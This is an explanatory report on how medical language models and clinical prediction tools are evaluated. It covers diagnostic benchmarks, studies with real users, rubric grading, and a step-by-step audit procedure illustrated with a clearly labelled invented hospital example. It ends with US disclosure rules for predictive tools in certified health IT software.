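Language models also answer medical questions directly. More than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health questions, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). Developers mostly test these models on written cases, which someone has edited beforehand. The table shows an invented example, in which a woman has a blood clot in her lung.

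| Exam vignette | What the patient might type |
|---|---|
| A 34-year-old woman has had breathlessness and sharp chest pain on breathing in for six hours. She takes a contraceptive pill and returned from a 12-hour flight three days ago. Her pulse is 112, her oxygen saturation is 91% and her left calf is swollen. Is the most likely diagnosis pneumonia, pulmonary embolism, muscle strain or a panic attack? | I think I pulled something in my side getting my suitcase down. It hurts to breathe in and I'm a bit puffed on the stairs, but I've had a cold and I'm really unfit. OK to take ibuprofen and go to work? |

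Whoever wrote the vignette included the flight, the pill and the calf because they point to a clot, and left out the cold and the suitcase because they point elsewhere. The writer also supplied measurements, used medical terms and made one of the four answers right. The patient doesn't mention the pill, perhaps because she doesn't think of it as medicine, and she may not have looked at her calf. A model that picks "pulmonary embolism" can recognize a clot from the signs in the vignette, but it might not ask this woman about her legs.

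### Taking the help away

Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, removed this help in steps. They started with 2,000 vignettes, most from a collection of questions like those in the American licensing exam. In their test, CRAFT-MD, a second language model plays the patient and answers questions in lay terms, using the facts in the vignette. A third model checks the diagnosis. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4, the best of the four models in the main comparison.

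| What GPT-4 received | With four answer options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Full vignette | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| Conversation with the simulated patient | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| Only the patient's first description | 52.0% | 13.3% |
| One-paragraph summary of the conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% |

GPT-4's accuracy fell 33 percentage points when the options were removed from the vignette, and 19 points when a conversation replaced the vignette. The summary, which contained only what the simulated patient had revealed, recovered just four of those 19 points. Most of the loss therefore probably came from facts that GPT-4 never drew out, or from the lay wording, rather than from the facts being scattered over many messages. GPT-4 is now an old model. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* later applied the method to neurosurgery board questions and also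 found that accuracy dropped in conversation.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft benchmark built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model being tested sees only a short opening summary of each case and must request every other finding. It asks questions and orders tests through a "gatekeeper", another language model that holds the full case file, before committing to one diagnosis. A "judge" model scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 counts as correct because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same.

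OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly and spent $7,850 per case on visits and tests. GPT-4o got 49.3% right at $2,745 per case. Twenty-one general physicians, who tried only the 56 newest cases, averaged 19.9% at $2,963. Microsoft's system, in which one model plays a panel of five doctors with different jobs, got 79.9% right at about $2,400. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795. On its own, o3 ordered a brain scan, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong.

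Much of the editing remains. The gatekeeper replies in clinical language, and each case has a known answer that journal editors thought worth teaching. In early trials, the gatekeeper replied "not available" when the published case lacked a result, so the doctor or model could tell that the request departed from the published workup. The researchers had it invent plausible results instead. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies found problems with only eight, but the gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis, so the results it invents could still be biased towards that diagnosis.

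The comparison also puts the physicians at a disadvantage, because they could not look anything up or consult a colleague, and in practice they would have referred many of these patients to specialists. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the benchmark can't measure how often a system would order a biopsy for someone who didn't need one.

Newer models still seem weaker in the early part of a case. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports on an April 2026 study that tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, on 29 cases revealed in stages. Every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses, which doctors use to decide what to ask next.

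### People at the keyboard

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated patient with real people. Its 1,298 British participants took part in 2024. Each read one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors, then had to name relevant conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home.

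When the models received the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

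The conversations lost information at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they worked alone, partly because participants left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants also left relevant conditions out of their final answers in many conversations where the model had mentioned them. The models offered 2.21 conditions on average, only about a third of them correct, and participants were not much better than chance at picking the right ones.

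The researchers also repeated the experiment with language models playing the participants. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios than people did. Their results for choosing an action only weakly predicted people's results. This is a problem for CRAFT-MD and similar tests, which rely on simulated patients.

The participants were not ill, and they worked from a page of symptoms that doctors had selected. The gap could be larger for sick people, who have no such page, though someone in pain may also try harder and know more about their own body. The three models are also out of date. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether people who use them will do better. A model that asks more questions could reduce the first loss, but the second also depends on how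 the model presents its suggestions and what the user does with them.

### Who writes the answer key

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades open-ended answers with rubrics that list what a good answer should or shouldn't contain. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, and that GPT-4.1 does the grading. According to *Medmarks* (2026), most of the conversations are synthetic, and the developers filtered them for relevance, realism and consistency before physicians wrote the rubrics. The consistency filter may have removed conversations in which patients contradict themselves, as real patients often do.

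The criteria carry different numbers of points, as ashyadav (2025) notes in *OpenAI Healthbench*, so a physician also has to decide how much each one matters. Suppose the rubric for the woman with the clot gives 10 points for sending her to an emergency department, 5 for asking about her medicines and 5 for plain language. An answer that only sends her to the emergency department scores 10 out of 20. An answer that asks about her medicines in plain language but tells her to go to work also scores 10, unless the physician thought to add a penalty for that advice.

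Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 physician judgments, usually two for each combination of answer and criterion, and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these combinations. Since the physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, this gives a kappa of roughly 0.37, about the same as for the Glasgow consultants. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other.

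Differences in how strictly physicians graded explained little of their disagreement on HealthBench, since the physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in grades. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that filling such gaps could reduce disagreement, though the gaps explain only about 3% of its variation. Filling them would also make the conversations more like exam vignettes. Asking for missing context is one of the skills HealthBench is meant to test, and physicians disagreed most when grading it.

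The choice of conversations and criteria also affects how far apart two models appear. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59.8% on the full benchmark and GPT-4o scored 32.0%. On a subset that uses only criteria validated by several physicians, o3 scored 92.8% and GPT-4o scored 88.7%. On 1,000 conversations chosen for difficulty, o3 scored 31.6% and GPT-4o scored zero.

OpenAI has since released HealthBench Professional, with 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that the benchmark's score adjusts for answer length, which can influence automated grading. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives scores of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 alone and 43.7 for physicians with unlimited time and web access. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT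 model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the cases came from physicians looking for the models' weaknesses, and that OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. Choosing cases this way probably lowered the models' scores, so it doesn't explain their lead over the physicians, but it makes the scores a poor guide to how either would do on everyday questions.

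In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski recounts OpenEvidence's complaint that HealthBench mostly rewards style. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, since its medical AI tool did worse than general models in a published comparison. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence against the rubrics in *When Rubrics Fail*. They took answers written by o3 and had another model insert a single clinical error, such as a wrong dose, into each. In a sample of 117 pairs of original and edited answers, clinicians judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

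Most often, the rubric gave both versions the same score. With ties counted as half, the original scored higher 59.9% of the time on HealthBench and barely more than half the time on HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question instead of 11. In one example, a hundredfold overdose barely changed the score. The rubrics were better at catching mistakes their writers could foresee, such as telling a patient to wait when the case was urgent, than at catching wrong doses, which are too numerous to list in advance.

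Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each claim against web searches. In pairs the rubric had scored as ties, this check flagged about 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, but some of those flags may have been correct, since nobody had verified the original answers.

### The same boy, three prompts

The prompt can also change a model's answer. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of the short 14-year-old boy and asked it to respond as the treating physician, as the insurer and as the boy's parents. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports that GPT-4 recommended growth hormone when answering as a paediatric endocrinologist, but gave a scientifically grounded argument for refusing to pay when answering as an insurance representative.

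A person asked to play either role could do the same, so this doesn't show that GPT-4 favours insurers or doctors. But it means that a test under one prompt is weak evidence about a product that uses another, and patients may never see the product's prompt. Yu and colleagues think it is useful that people can steer a model this way, but they ask how far a physician should be able to steer it and whose values should prevail.

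The role a user claims can also affect which studies a model finds. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with web search on questions from 20 Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical research. The chatbots retrieved more of the relevant studies when the user posed as a researcher than as a clinician or a patient.

Adding examples to a prompt can also have unexpected effects. Isaac Kohane, a co-author of the growth-hormone paper, decided which patient should come first in 200 simulated pairs and compared three models' choices with his. According to Harvard Magazine, showing the models some sample decisions brought GPT-4 closer to Kohane's choices but moved Claude further away. A hospital that puts its own past decisions into a prompt should therefore check whether they bring the model's choices closer to its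 own.

### Measuring a model's leanings

A model may also lean towards certain values when nobody assigns it a role. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested four models on one vignette about cancer and one about heart disease. Each model rated its own recommendation from 1 (conservative) to 5 (aggressive). With no stated preference, the average rating was 3.5 for GPT-5.2, 3.0 for DeepSeek-R1, and 2.0 for both Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. The study was partly meant to provide data for proposed labels that would disclose a model's values.

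Basu then added statements such as a wish to put quality of life before length of life. The models acknowledged the patient's preference every time, but their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. That is 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift, which is four points. (The paper also gives a range of 3% to 7%, which doesn't match its own figures.)

A small shift isn't always a failure. A patient with chest discomfort may need the same first test whatever they prefer, and a model that starts at 2 can become only one point more conservative. Because the study used two vignettes and had models rate themselves, it is best read as a trial of the method.

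Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, used 50 dilemmas, 12 models and 25 American physicians. Each dilemma offers two reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or letting them go. The researchers labelled each option +1, 0 or −1 for whether it promotes, leaves alone or violates four values: autonomy (A), beneficence or doing good (B), nonmaleficence or avoiding harm (N), and justice (J). If Δ is the first option's label minus the second's, the model of a decision-maker is:

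log-odds of choosing the first option = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

Someone who keeps choosing the option that respects the patient's wishes gets a large w_A. The researchers then convert the four weights into shares that add up to 100%.

Autonomy's share was 43.7% for the physicians as a group, but only 6.1% to 12.8% for four of the models (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro). The other eight models were no further from the physicians' group profile than most individual physicians were.

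These shares depend on the labels. When other physicians relabelled the options, the models stayed in much the same order of distance from the panel, but only two of the 12 kept the same ranking of all four values. The finding that four models differ from these physicians is therefore more reliable than any claim that a particular model puts justice above beneficence. The panel was also a convenience sample, recruited mainly through academic medical centres.

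Most models gave the same answer to a dilemma nearly every time, even though at most 70% of the physicians chose the same option in 24 of the 50 dilemmas. This comparison is a little unfair, because each model answered ten times and each physician once, and a single physician might be just as consistent. But a patient can ask for a second doctor, while a hospital that installs one model exposes every patient to the same leanings. The models differed from each other about as much as the physicians did, so the hospital's choice of model matters.

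The dilemmas are heavily edited too. A language model drafted them, physicians rejected 60 of the 110 they reviewed, and the final versions rule out any obvious third option. In practice, a doctor deciding whether to hold a psychiatric patient could also phone a relative or keep talking to the patient for another hour.

### What an edited case is good for

Chandak and colleagues defend this design by arguing that choices are comparable only if everyone has the same information. Several of the other experiments also depend on a fixed case. If the rest of the case changed too, nobody could tell how one wrong dose affects a score or how the insurer's role affects a recommendation.

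Edited cases are also quick to repeat. CRAFT-MD can run 10,000 conversations in two or three days, with about 16 hours of expert checking, whereas Johri and colleagues estimate that people would need about 1,150 hours. Edited cases also put no patients at risk. In Bean and colleagues' study, two participants sent a model very similar messages describing a bleed around the brain. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room, which could have been fatal for a real patient.

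These are good reasons to test on edited cases first. A model that misses the clot when it is given the flight, the pill and the calf symptoms is unlikely to find it from a message about a suitcase. But passing an edited case is much weaker evidence that a model will work well for the people using it. Bean and colleagues also gave their models exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right.

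How well a test score predicts a model's performance in use depends on who will supply the facts. If a hospital wants a model to read referral letters, a vignette is a fair imitation of the real input, because another doctor has already selected the findings and put them in medical language. Bean and colleagues recommend testing a model with members of the public before releasing it to people who will type in their own symptoms.

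## How to test a formulation

Watching people use a chatbot can reveal problems that don't show up in edited cases. But a prediction model usually runs in the background on every patient, so a hospital has to look for problems mainly in its own records. Three guides explain how. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) sketches questions for deciding whether a prediction task makes sense at all. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) describes how to find and fix a badly chosen target. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) explains how to search for a tool's errors and decide what to do about them.

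The table combines their advice with methods from other studies into eight steps for a hospital committee or an outside auditor.

| Step | What it needs | Sign of trouble | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down each choice, its alternatives and who made it | The developer's documents and talks with the tool's users | Nobody can name the outcome the model predicts | Whether the choice was right |
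| 2. Compare groups at equal scores | Scores, group membership and an outcome other than the training label | One group is sicker at the same score | Whether that outcome is also biased |
| 3. Rescore and retrain under rival choices | Data on each rival outcome | Results depend heavily on one choice | Which rival is right |
| 4. Count the patients who gain or lose a flag | Two lists of flagged patients | Many patients change places while the AUROC stays the same | Whether a flag would help them |
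| 5. Stop at clinicians' first action | Times of orders and calls | Most correct alerts come later | Whether an earlier alert would change care |
| 6. Have several clinicians label the same charts | A sample of charts and at least two reviewers | Reviewers often disagree | Mistakes that all the reviewers share |
| 7. Run the model silently | Live data for a few months | More false alerts than the old records predicted | How staff will respond to alerts |
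| 8. Take the remaining conflicts to patients and clinicians | Results in plain numbers | People reject a tradeoff that developers made for them | An answer that suits everyone |

An invented example shows how the steps work. A hospital treats 10,000 ward patients a year, each for one stay, and is considering a model that predicts unplanned transfer to intensive care. Last year 400 patients had such a transfer. The model would have raised alerts for 1,000 patients, including 240 of the 400, so its sensitivity is 60% and its PPV is 24%. Its AUROC is 0.88, as the vendor promised.

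### Write down the choices

The playbook starts with a list of every algorithm in the organisation and a senior person who keeps it up to date. For each tool, someone then writes down the ideal target and the actual one, which can be hard to find. In the playbook's example, a team leader says that a tool predicts "risk", and only the developer's promotional material states that it predicts next year's costs. In another entry, on models that predict missed appointments, a clinic wants to know who will choose not to come, but the label also covers people who couldn't get there.

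Coston and colleagues suggest that the committee ask what it would want to know from an oracle who could see the future. The committee then compares the oracle's answer with the outcomes in the data and considers for which patients the two are most likely to differ. It also checks whether the inputs have a plausible link to the outcome and whether the patients in the training data resemble its own. Coston and colleagues prefer open questions because yes-or-no checklists tend to be written as if the tool will go ahead.

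The invented committee would ask the oracle whether a patient's organs will start to fail. The vendor chose ICU transfer because every hospital records it. The committee expects organ failure and ICU transfer to differ when the ICU is full, and perhaps when a patient can't tell a nurse in English that they feel worse. It records these points and any choices that an AI agent suggested, because experts in the trial that Zhang and Coston cite often adopted their agent's preference.

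### Compare groups on another outcome

The committee sorts patients by score and looks at those in the second-highest tenth, just below the alert threshold. It checks for new organ failure, an outcome the model didn't learn from, using blood tests, oxygen levels and blood pressure.

| | Limited English | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 800 |
| ICU transfers | 12 (6%) | 48 (6%) |
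| New organ failure | 36 (18%) | 80 (10%) |

An ordinary calibration check would show no problem, because both groups had the same rate of transfer. But organ failure was 8 percentage points more common among patients with limited English (95% confidence interval about 2 to 14). Staff may have recognised their illness later, but we can't establish the reason from these figures.

Clinicians can help choose the comparison outcome. In the playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues describe an emergency department whose doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would least want to miss. The team translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes in the records, and found that the existing triage system caught critical conditions much better in White patients than in Black patients.

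This kind of check can also support a developer's choice of proxy. Coston and colleagues cite a child welfare tool that predicts whether authorities will remove a child from home. Children with higher scores were also at greater risk of a hospital visit for an injury, which the tool's developers took as evidence that removal was a reasonable proxy for harm.

Organ failure is also a biased measure, because kidney failure goes undetected without a blood test. The playbook recommends using several measures for this reason. To find people with poorly controlled diabetes, one of its partners trained a model only on patients who had had a blood sugar test. It then applied the model to everyone and planned to send home-testing kits to untested patients with high scores. Sending kits costs more than reusing old records, but it provides labels for people whose records lack them.

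### Change what counts as a case

The committee next keeps the model and its 1,000 alerts, and changes only the definition of a case.

| What counts as a case | Cases | Cases with an alert | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICU transfer at any time after the alert | 400 | 240 | 60% | 24% |
| ICU transfer within 24 hours of the alert | 400 | 180 | 45% | 18% |
| ICU transfer or ward death | 480 | 260 | 54% | 26% |
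| ICU transfer or ward death, excluding palliative care patients | 420 | 248 | 59% | 26% |
| New organ failure | 500 | 230 | 46% | 23% |

(The fourth row also excludes 50 alerts for palliative care patients.)

The PPV is almost the same for transfer and organ failure, so a committee that looked only at PPV would not see that the model misses more than half of the organ failures. Of the 500 patients with organ failure, 160 never went to the ICU and never triggered an alert. The vendor's test counts all 160 as correct predictions.

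A common kind of audit would also miss those patients. Liu and colleagues recommend reviewing a model's errors one by one for patterns. In their example, a system that detects hip fractures on X-rays was wrong in 2.5% of cases overall, but an auditor noticed that many of the errors involved abnormal bones or joints. After someone had labelled all such images, the error rate among them was 50%. This is a good way to find failures that an average hides, but the auditor starts from cases where the model and the label disagree, and so never reviews a patient whom both got wrong.

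Exclusions can hide problems too. Coston and colleagues cite a study of loans in which the gaps between groups looked smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants. A hospital that tests a model only on patients with complete records could make the same mistake.

### Count the patients who change places

The hospital also trains its own model to predict organ failure, using the same inputs and records from earlier years. On last year's patients, this model has an AUROC of 0.88 for organ failure, the same as the vendor's model has for transfer. The hospital sets its own model's threshold to flag 1,000 patients as well, and only 700 patients are on both lists.

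| Flagged by | Patients | ICU transfers | Organ failures | Limited English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 700 | 195 | 200 | 70 |
| Transfer model only | 300 | 45 | 30 | 30 |
| Organ failure model only | 300 | 15 | 100 | 80 |

If the hospital switched to its own model, 300 patients would lose a flag and 300 others would gain one. The alerts would cover 70 more patients with organ failure and 30 fewer who went to the ICU. The number of flagged patients with limited English would rise from 100 to 150. The two AUROCs don't show these changes because the models predict different outcomes, and each AUROC measures how well a model predicts its own.

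*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) reports something similar in the records of 2,676 real patients, most of them in a coma after a cardiac arrest. When doctors see no chance that such a patient will wake up, the family usually agrees to stop life support. The patient then dies, and nobody can know whether they would have recovered. This happened to 1,650 of the patients.

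The researchers built ten models that handled these missing labels differently. For one, they left out the 1,650 patients. For another, they assumed that stopping treatment had always been right, and for a third, they gave each patient the outcome of the most similar patient whose treatment had continued. Others used estimates from a panel of 38 experts. On patients with known outcomes, the ten models' AUROCs ranged only from 0.921 to 0.927.

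For the patients whose treatment had stopped, the models' predictions differed widely. Doctors often treat a recovery chance of 1% or less as grounds for withdrawing life support. One model put 0.6% of these patients at or below that level, and another put 52% there. For 323 patients, about one in five, at least one model predicted a chance of 1% or less while another predicted more than 10%. Recalibrating the models wouldn't fix this, because they also ranked the patients differently. Predictions for patients with known outcomes differed too, though less, so some of the disagreement is probably ordinary variation between models. But the researchers couldn't use the AUROCs to choose among the models.

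### Stop when clinicians act

Next, the committee uses the first rapid response call, lactate test or blood culture as a proxy for when staff recognized the problem. In 150 of the 240 transfers that the model caught, the alert came after one of these. The alert therefore came first in only 90 of 400 transfers, or 23%, compared with the 60% in the vendor's test. The later alerts may still be useful, as the CONCERN trial showed, and another proxy could give a different count.

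Images can also contain signs that clinicians have already acted. Liu and colleagues describe a model for finding a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray. Many patients in the data already had a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, and the model had learned to use the tube as a sign of the condition. Its overall AUROC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for patients with drains and only 0.77 for those without, who are the ones still waiting for a diagnosis.

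### Measure disagreement between reviewers

Two senior doctors at the invented hospital read the same 200 charts, half of them from patients with alerts, and decide whether each patient deteriorated. Each doctor says 60 patients deteriorated, but they agree on only 40 of these. They also agree that 120 patients did not deteriorate, so their overall agreement is 80%, compared with 58% expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.52.

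If one doctor's yes is enough, 80 patients count as cases, but only 40 do if both doctors must agree. The committee should choose the rule before it sees how the model scores under each.

In the cardiac arrest study, three experts rated each patient's chance of recovery. Schoeffer and colleagues found that, among patients whose treatment had stopped, a model trained on the average rating gave about 7% a chance of 1% or less. When they trained on the most hopeful of the three ratings, that share fell to 0.6%. They recommend that developers report how they constructed the labels, why they chose that method, what assumptions it relies on and which choices were arbitrary. They also suggest building tools that predict something less uncertain, such as whether experts have agreed about similar patients.

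### Run the model without showing the scores

The invented hospital then runs a silent evaluation on 2,500 patients over three months, with the scores hidden from clinicians. Based on last year's records, the committee expects 250 alerts, 60 of them correct. It gets 330 alerts, 50 of them correct, so the PPV is 15% instead of the expected 24%.

Sensitivity also falls, from 60% to 50%, but with only 100 transfers in the period, that could be chance. The increase in false alerts is too large to be chance. The hospital finds that nurses often enter vital signs an hour or two late. Last year's records show when nurses took each reading rather than when they entered it, so it looked as though the model would have had the readings sooner.

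Performance can also fall at a threshold that looked sensible earlier. *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2022) reports that the audit of the hip fracture system found lower sensitivity at the threshold its developers had chosen in advance. Liu and colleagues suggest agreeing on a minimum performance before launch and removing the tool if it falls below that. They warn that hospitals often lack reliable labels for live patients and may have to depend on incident reports and staff feedback, which miss many errors.

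### Take the remaining conflicts to people

The committee now knows that its own model would catch 70 more organ failures and 30 fewer transfers than the vendor's, but it can't determine from the data whether that is a good trade. An intensive care doctor might accept it because staff already know about most patients heading for the ICU. Nurses might object to any list of 1,000 patients. Families could reasonably disagree about whether an alert should go off for someone in palliative care.

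Stanford's ethics assessments, which Mahamadou and colleagues studied, offer one way to start these conversations. Interviewers ask patients, clinicians and developers whether some people are more likely to be harmed than others, without giving them a list of groups. One clinician couldn't think of any way a tool for skipping blood tests would be unfair to racial minorities, but worried about patients on dialysis, whose results fluctuate.

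Patients can also take part earlier. The playbook describes a health insurer whose ethics committee included patients and wrote a framework for buying and using algorithms. Coston and colleagues suggest that an independent board could review the answers to their questions, much as ethics boards review medical research. They acknowledge that the board's decisions would depend partly on its members.

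### Evidence that audits change decisions

No published trial seems to have compared hospitals that audit their tools with hospitals that don't, so it is unclear how often an audit changes a decision or whether patients do better as a result.

Some individual cases are encouraging. The cost-prediction study led the manufacturer to repeat the analysis and test a new label. The hip fracture audit led to a proposal to exclude patients with deformed hips if further monitoring confirmed the problem. The playbook draws on work with dozens of organisations, but its success stories are its authors' own accounts. Mahamadou and colleagues don't report whether Stanford changed any of the three tools after the interviews. Coston and colleagues present their questions as a sketch for others to develop and test, and stress that good answers would not be enough to justify using a tool.

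Even basic information about testing is incomplete. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a plan for a review that would count how many randomised trials of AI devices report the devices' errors or results for subgroups.

The main reason to take these steps is therefore that they can find problems. That justifies trying the ones that take little effort, but a hospital shouldn't assume that an audited tool is safe.

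### Objections to the procedure

Every label reflects someone's values, organ failure as much as ICU transfer, but replacing one label with another can still help because some suit a decision better. If the hospital wants to send a nurse to patients whose organs are failing, a label that leaves out half of them because they never reached the ICU is a poor choice. When several reasonable labels lead to the same conclusion, the committee can be more confident in it, provided the labels don't share a bias.

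A more serious worry is that testing many combinations makes it easy to pick a flattering one. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) studied this with a model that predicts who has public health insurance. Nine ordinary design decisions, such as how to group ages and which variables to leave out, produced 61,440 possible combinations. They also varied how they evaluated a finished model, with two ways to group people by race, two ways to handle small groups and seven choices of test population. The same model's fairness could look very different across these 28 evaluations.

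They propose multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every combination and publish the whole range of results. The invented hospital has three targets, two rules for palliative care and two time windows, which make 12 combinations. If the model's sensitivity ranges from 35% to 60% across them, a vendor who quotes only the 60% is easy to challenge. The committee should list the combinations before seeing any results, so that it can't drop those with inconvenient results.

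The list should also be short. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) repeats the advice that alternative measures belong in one analysis only if they are equally valid measures of the same concept. Transfer and organ failure could both pass as measures of deterioration, but next year's costs could not. Whether to predict costs at all is a question about the tool's purpose. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (2026) likewise recommends a small set of plausible models and shows that running many tests can mislead. In its example about disability in later life, financial stress was statistically significant in half of the models, but in none after a correction for multiple testing. A committee that compares dozens of patient groups should check any surprising gap in new data.

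Vendors often refuse to share their models, but most of the procedure needs only the scores and the hospital's own records. Liu and colleagues estimate that submitting new cases and seeing the results provides most of the benefit of full access. The main exception is retraining, which a hospital can't do with a vendor's model. It can instead build a rough model of its own, as the invented hospital did, to see who would gain a flag under another label. It can also ask for a description of the training patients before it signs a contract. If a vendor won't even disclose what the model predicts, the hospital has a good reason not to buy the model.

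Testing is harder for small hospitals. Liu and colleagues note concerns in Britain and Australia that few clinicians have the right training. A hospital a tenth the size of the invented one would also have only 20 patients with limited English in the comparison by language, and the same 8-point gap would have a confidence interval from about −10 to 26 points. The hospital would need to pool its data with others or use an outside auditor.

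It could still do some of the testing alone. *From Algorithm to Bedside* offers clinicians seven questions, including what decision the tool changes, how the developers defined the label and who is accountable when the tool fails. A doctor and a nurse could ask the vendor these questions in an afternoon, then read 50 charts together and note where they disagree with the label.

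## What developers must disclose and who checks

A vendor can decline to answer a doctor's questions unless a rule or contract requires an answer. Since January 2025, American rules have required many vendors to disclose 31 facts about their predictive tools, but that requirement ends on December 28, 2026. Even with all 31 facts, a hospital might not learn what counted as a case when the developer trained the model.

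### The 31 attributes

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for electronic record software. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all American acute care hospitals outside the federal system use certified software, according to ONC figures cited in a letter from the California Department of Justice (2026). A 2023 rule, HTI-1, required developers who supply predictive tools as part of this software to make 31 "source attributes" available to selected users at each hospital, and to analyse and reduce each tool's risks.

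ONC's guide to the requirement, *Decision support interventions* (2024), lists the 31 attributes in nine groups. Fourteen attributes describe the tool's output, purpose, limits, training data and inputs, along with who made it and who funded it. Two describe how the developer tried to make it fair. The other 15 cover outside testing, performance, maintenance and updates.

Some of these disclosures reveal parts of the formulation. The developer must describe the value the tool outputs, the patients and decisions it is meant for, and the criteria for including patients in the training data. But the regulation doesn't mention the label, and the only inputs it names are nine kinds of demographic, social and health-status data, such as race, sex, language and date of birth.

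Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model came out before the rule. The table's entries for it are invented, but all of them would have been true.

| Attribute | Possible entry | What the hospital still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Value produced as output | A score for the risk of sepsis | A case meant a stay with a sepsis billing code |
| Intended use | Early warning of sepsis | Onset meant the time a clinician intervened |
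| Use of the nine kinds of data | A yes or no for each | Antibiotic orders were also an input |
| Validity in the developer's test data | AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 | Which patients and scores the test left out |

The regulation set only a minimum for inputs, so a conscientious developer could have added all of this. But no attribute covers why the developer chose one target or label over another.

The fairness attributes have a similar gap. The developer of the cost-prediction tool could have reported, correctly, that its scores were well calibrated for spending in both Black and White patients. If the developer had entered "total medical spending next year" as the output, an attentive committee might have asked whether spending was a good measure of need, but "risk score" would have given the committee little reason to ask.

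Developers could also omit information for 11 of the 31 attributes, including all four on outside testing, as long as the software indicated that the information was unavailable.

The duty to manage risks could have gone further, because it required developers to analyse each tool's validity, reliability and fairness, among other things. But the regulation doesn't specify whether the analysis of validity must cover whether the target measures the right construct, or only the model's accuracy against its own label.

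### Why the government dropped the requirement

ONC finalised HTI-5, the rule that removes both duties, on October 26, 2026. The rule cuts 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). ONC had proposed cutting 34 criteria and dropped many of those cuts, but it still removed the attributes. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule also removes developers' duty to keep reviewing their risk management and updating the attributes.

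The $1.55 billion in that title is the estimated saving from the whole rule, and dropping the attributes alone would save less. The figure is the present value of $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7%.

ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the cuts as a way to reduce the burden on developers and support innovation. Nonalgorithmic's commentary on the rule, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), summarises the reasons for dropping the attributes: clinicians rarely opened them during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. In the proposal, ONC had also argued that technology companies outside the certification programme did not face the same requirement.

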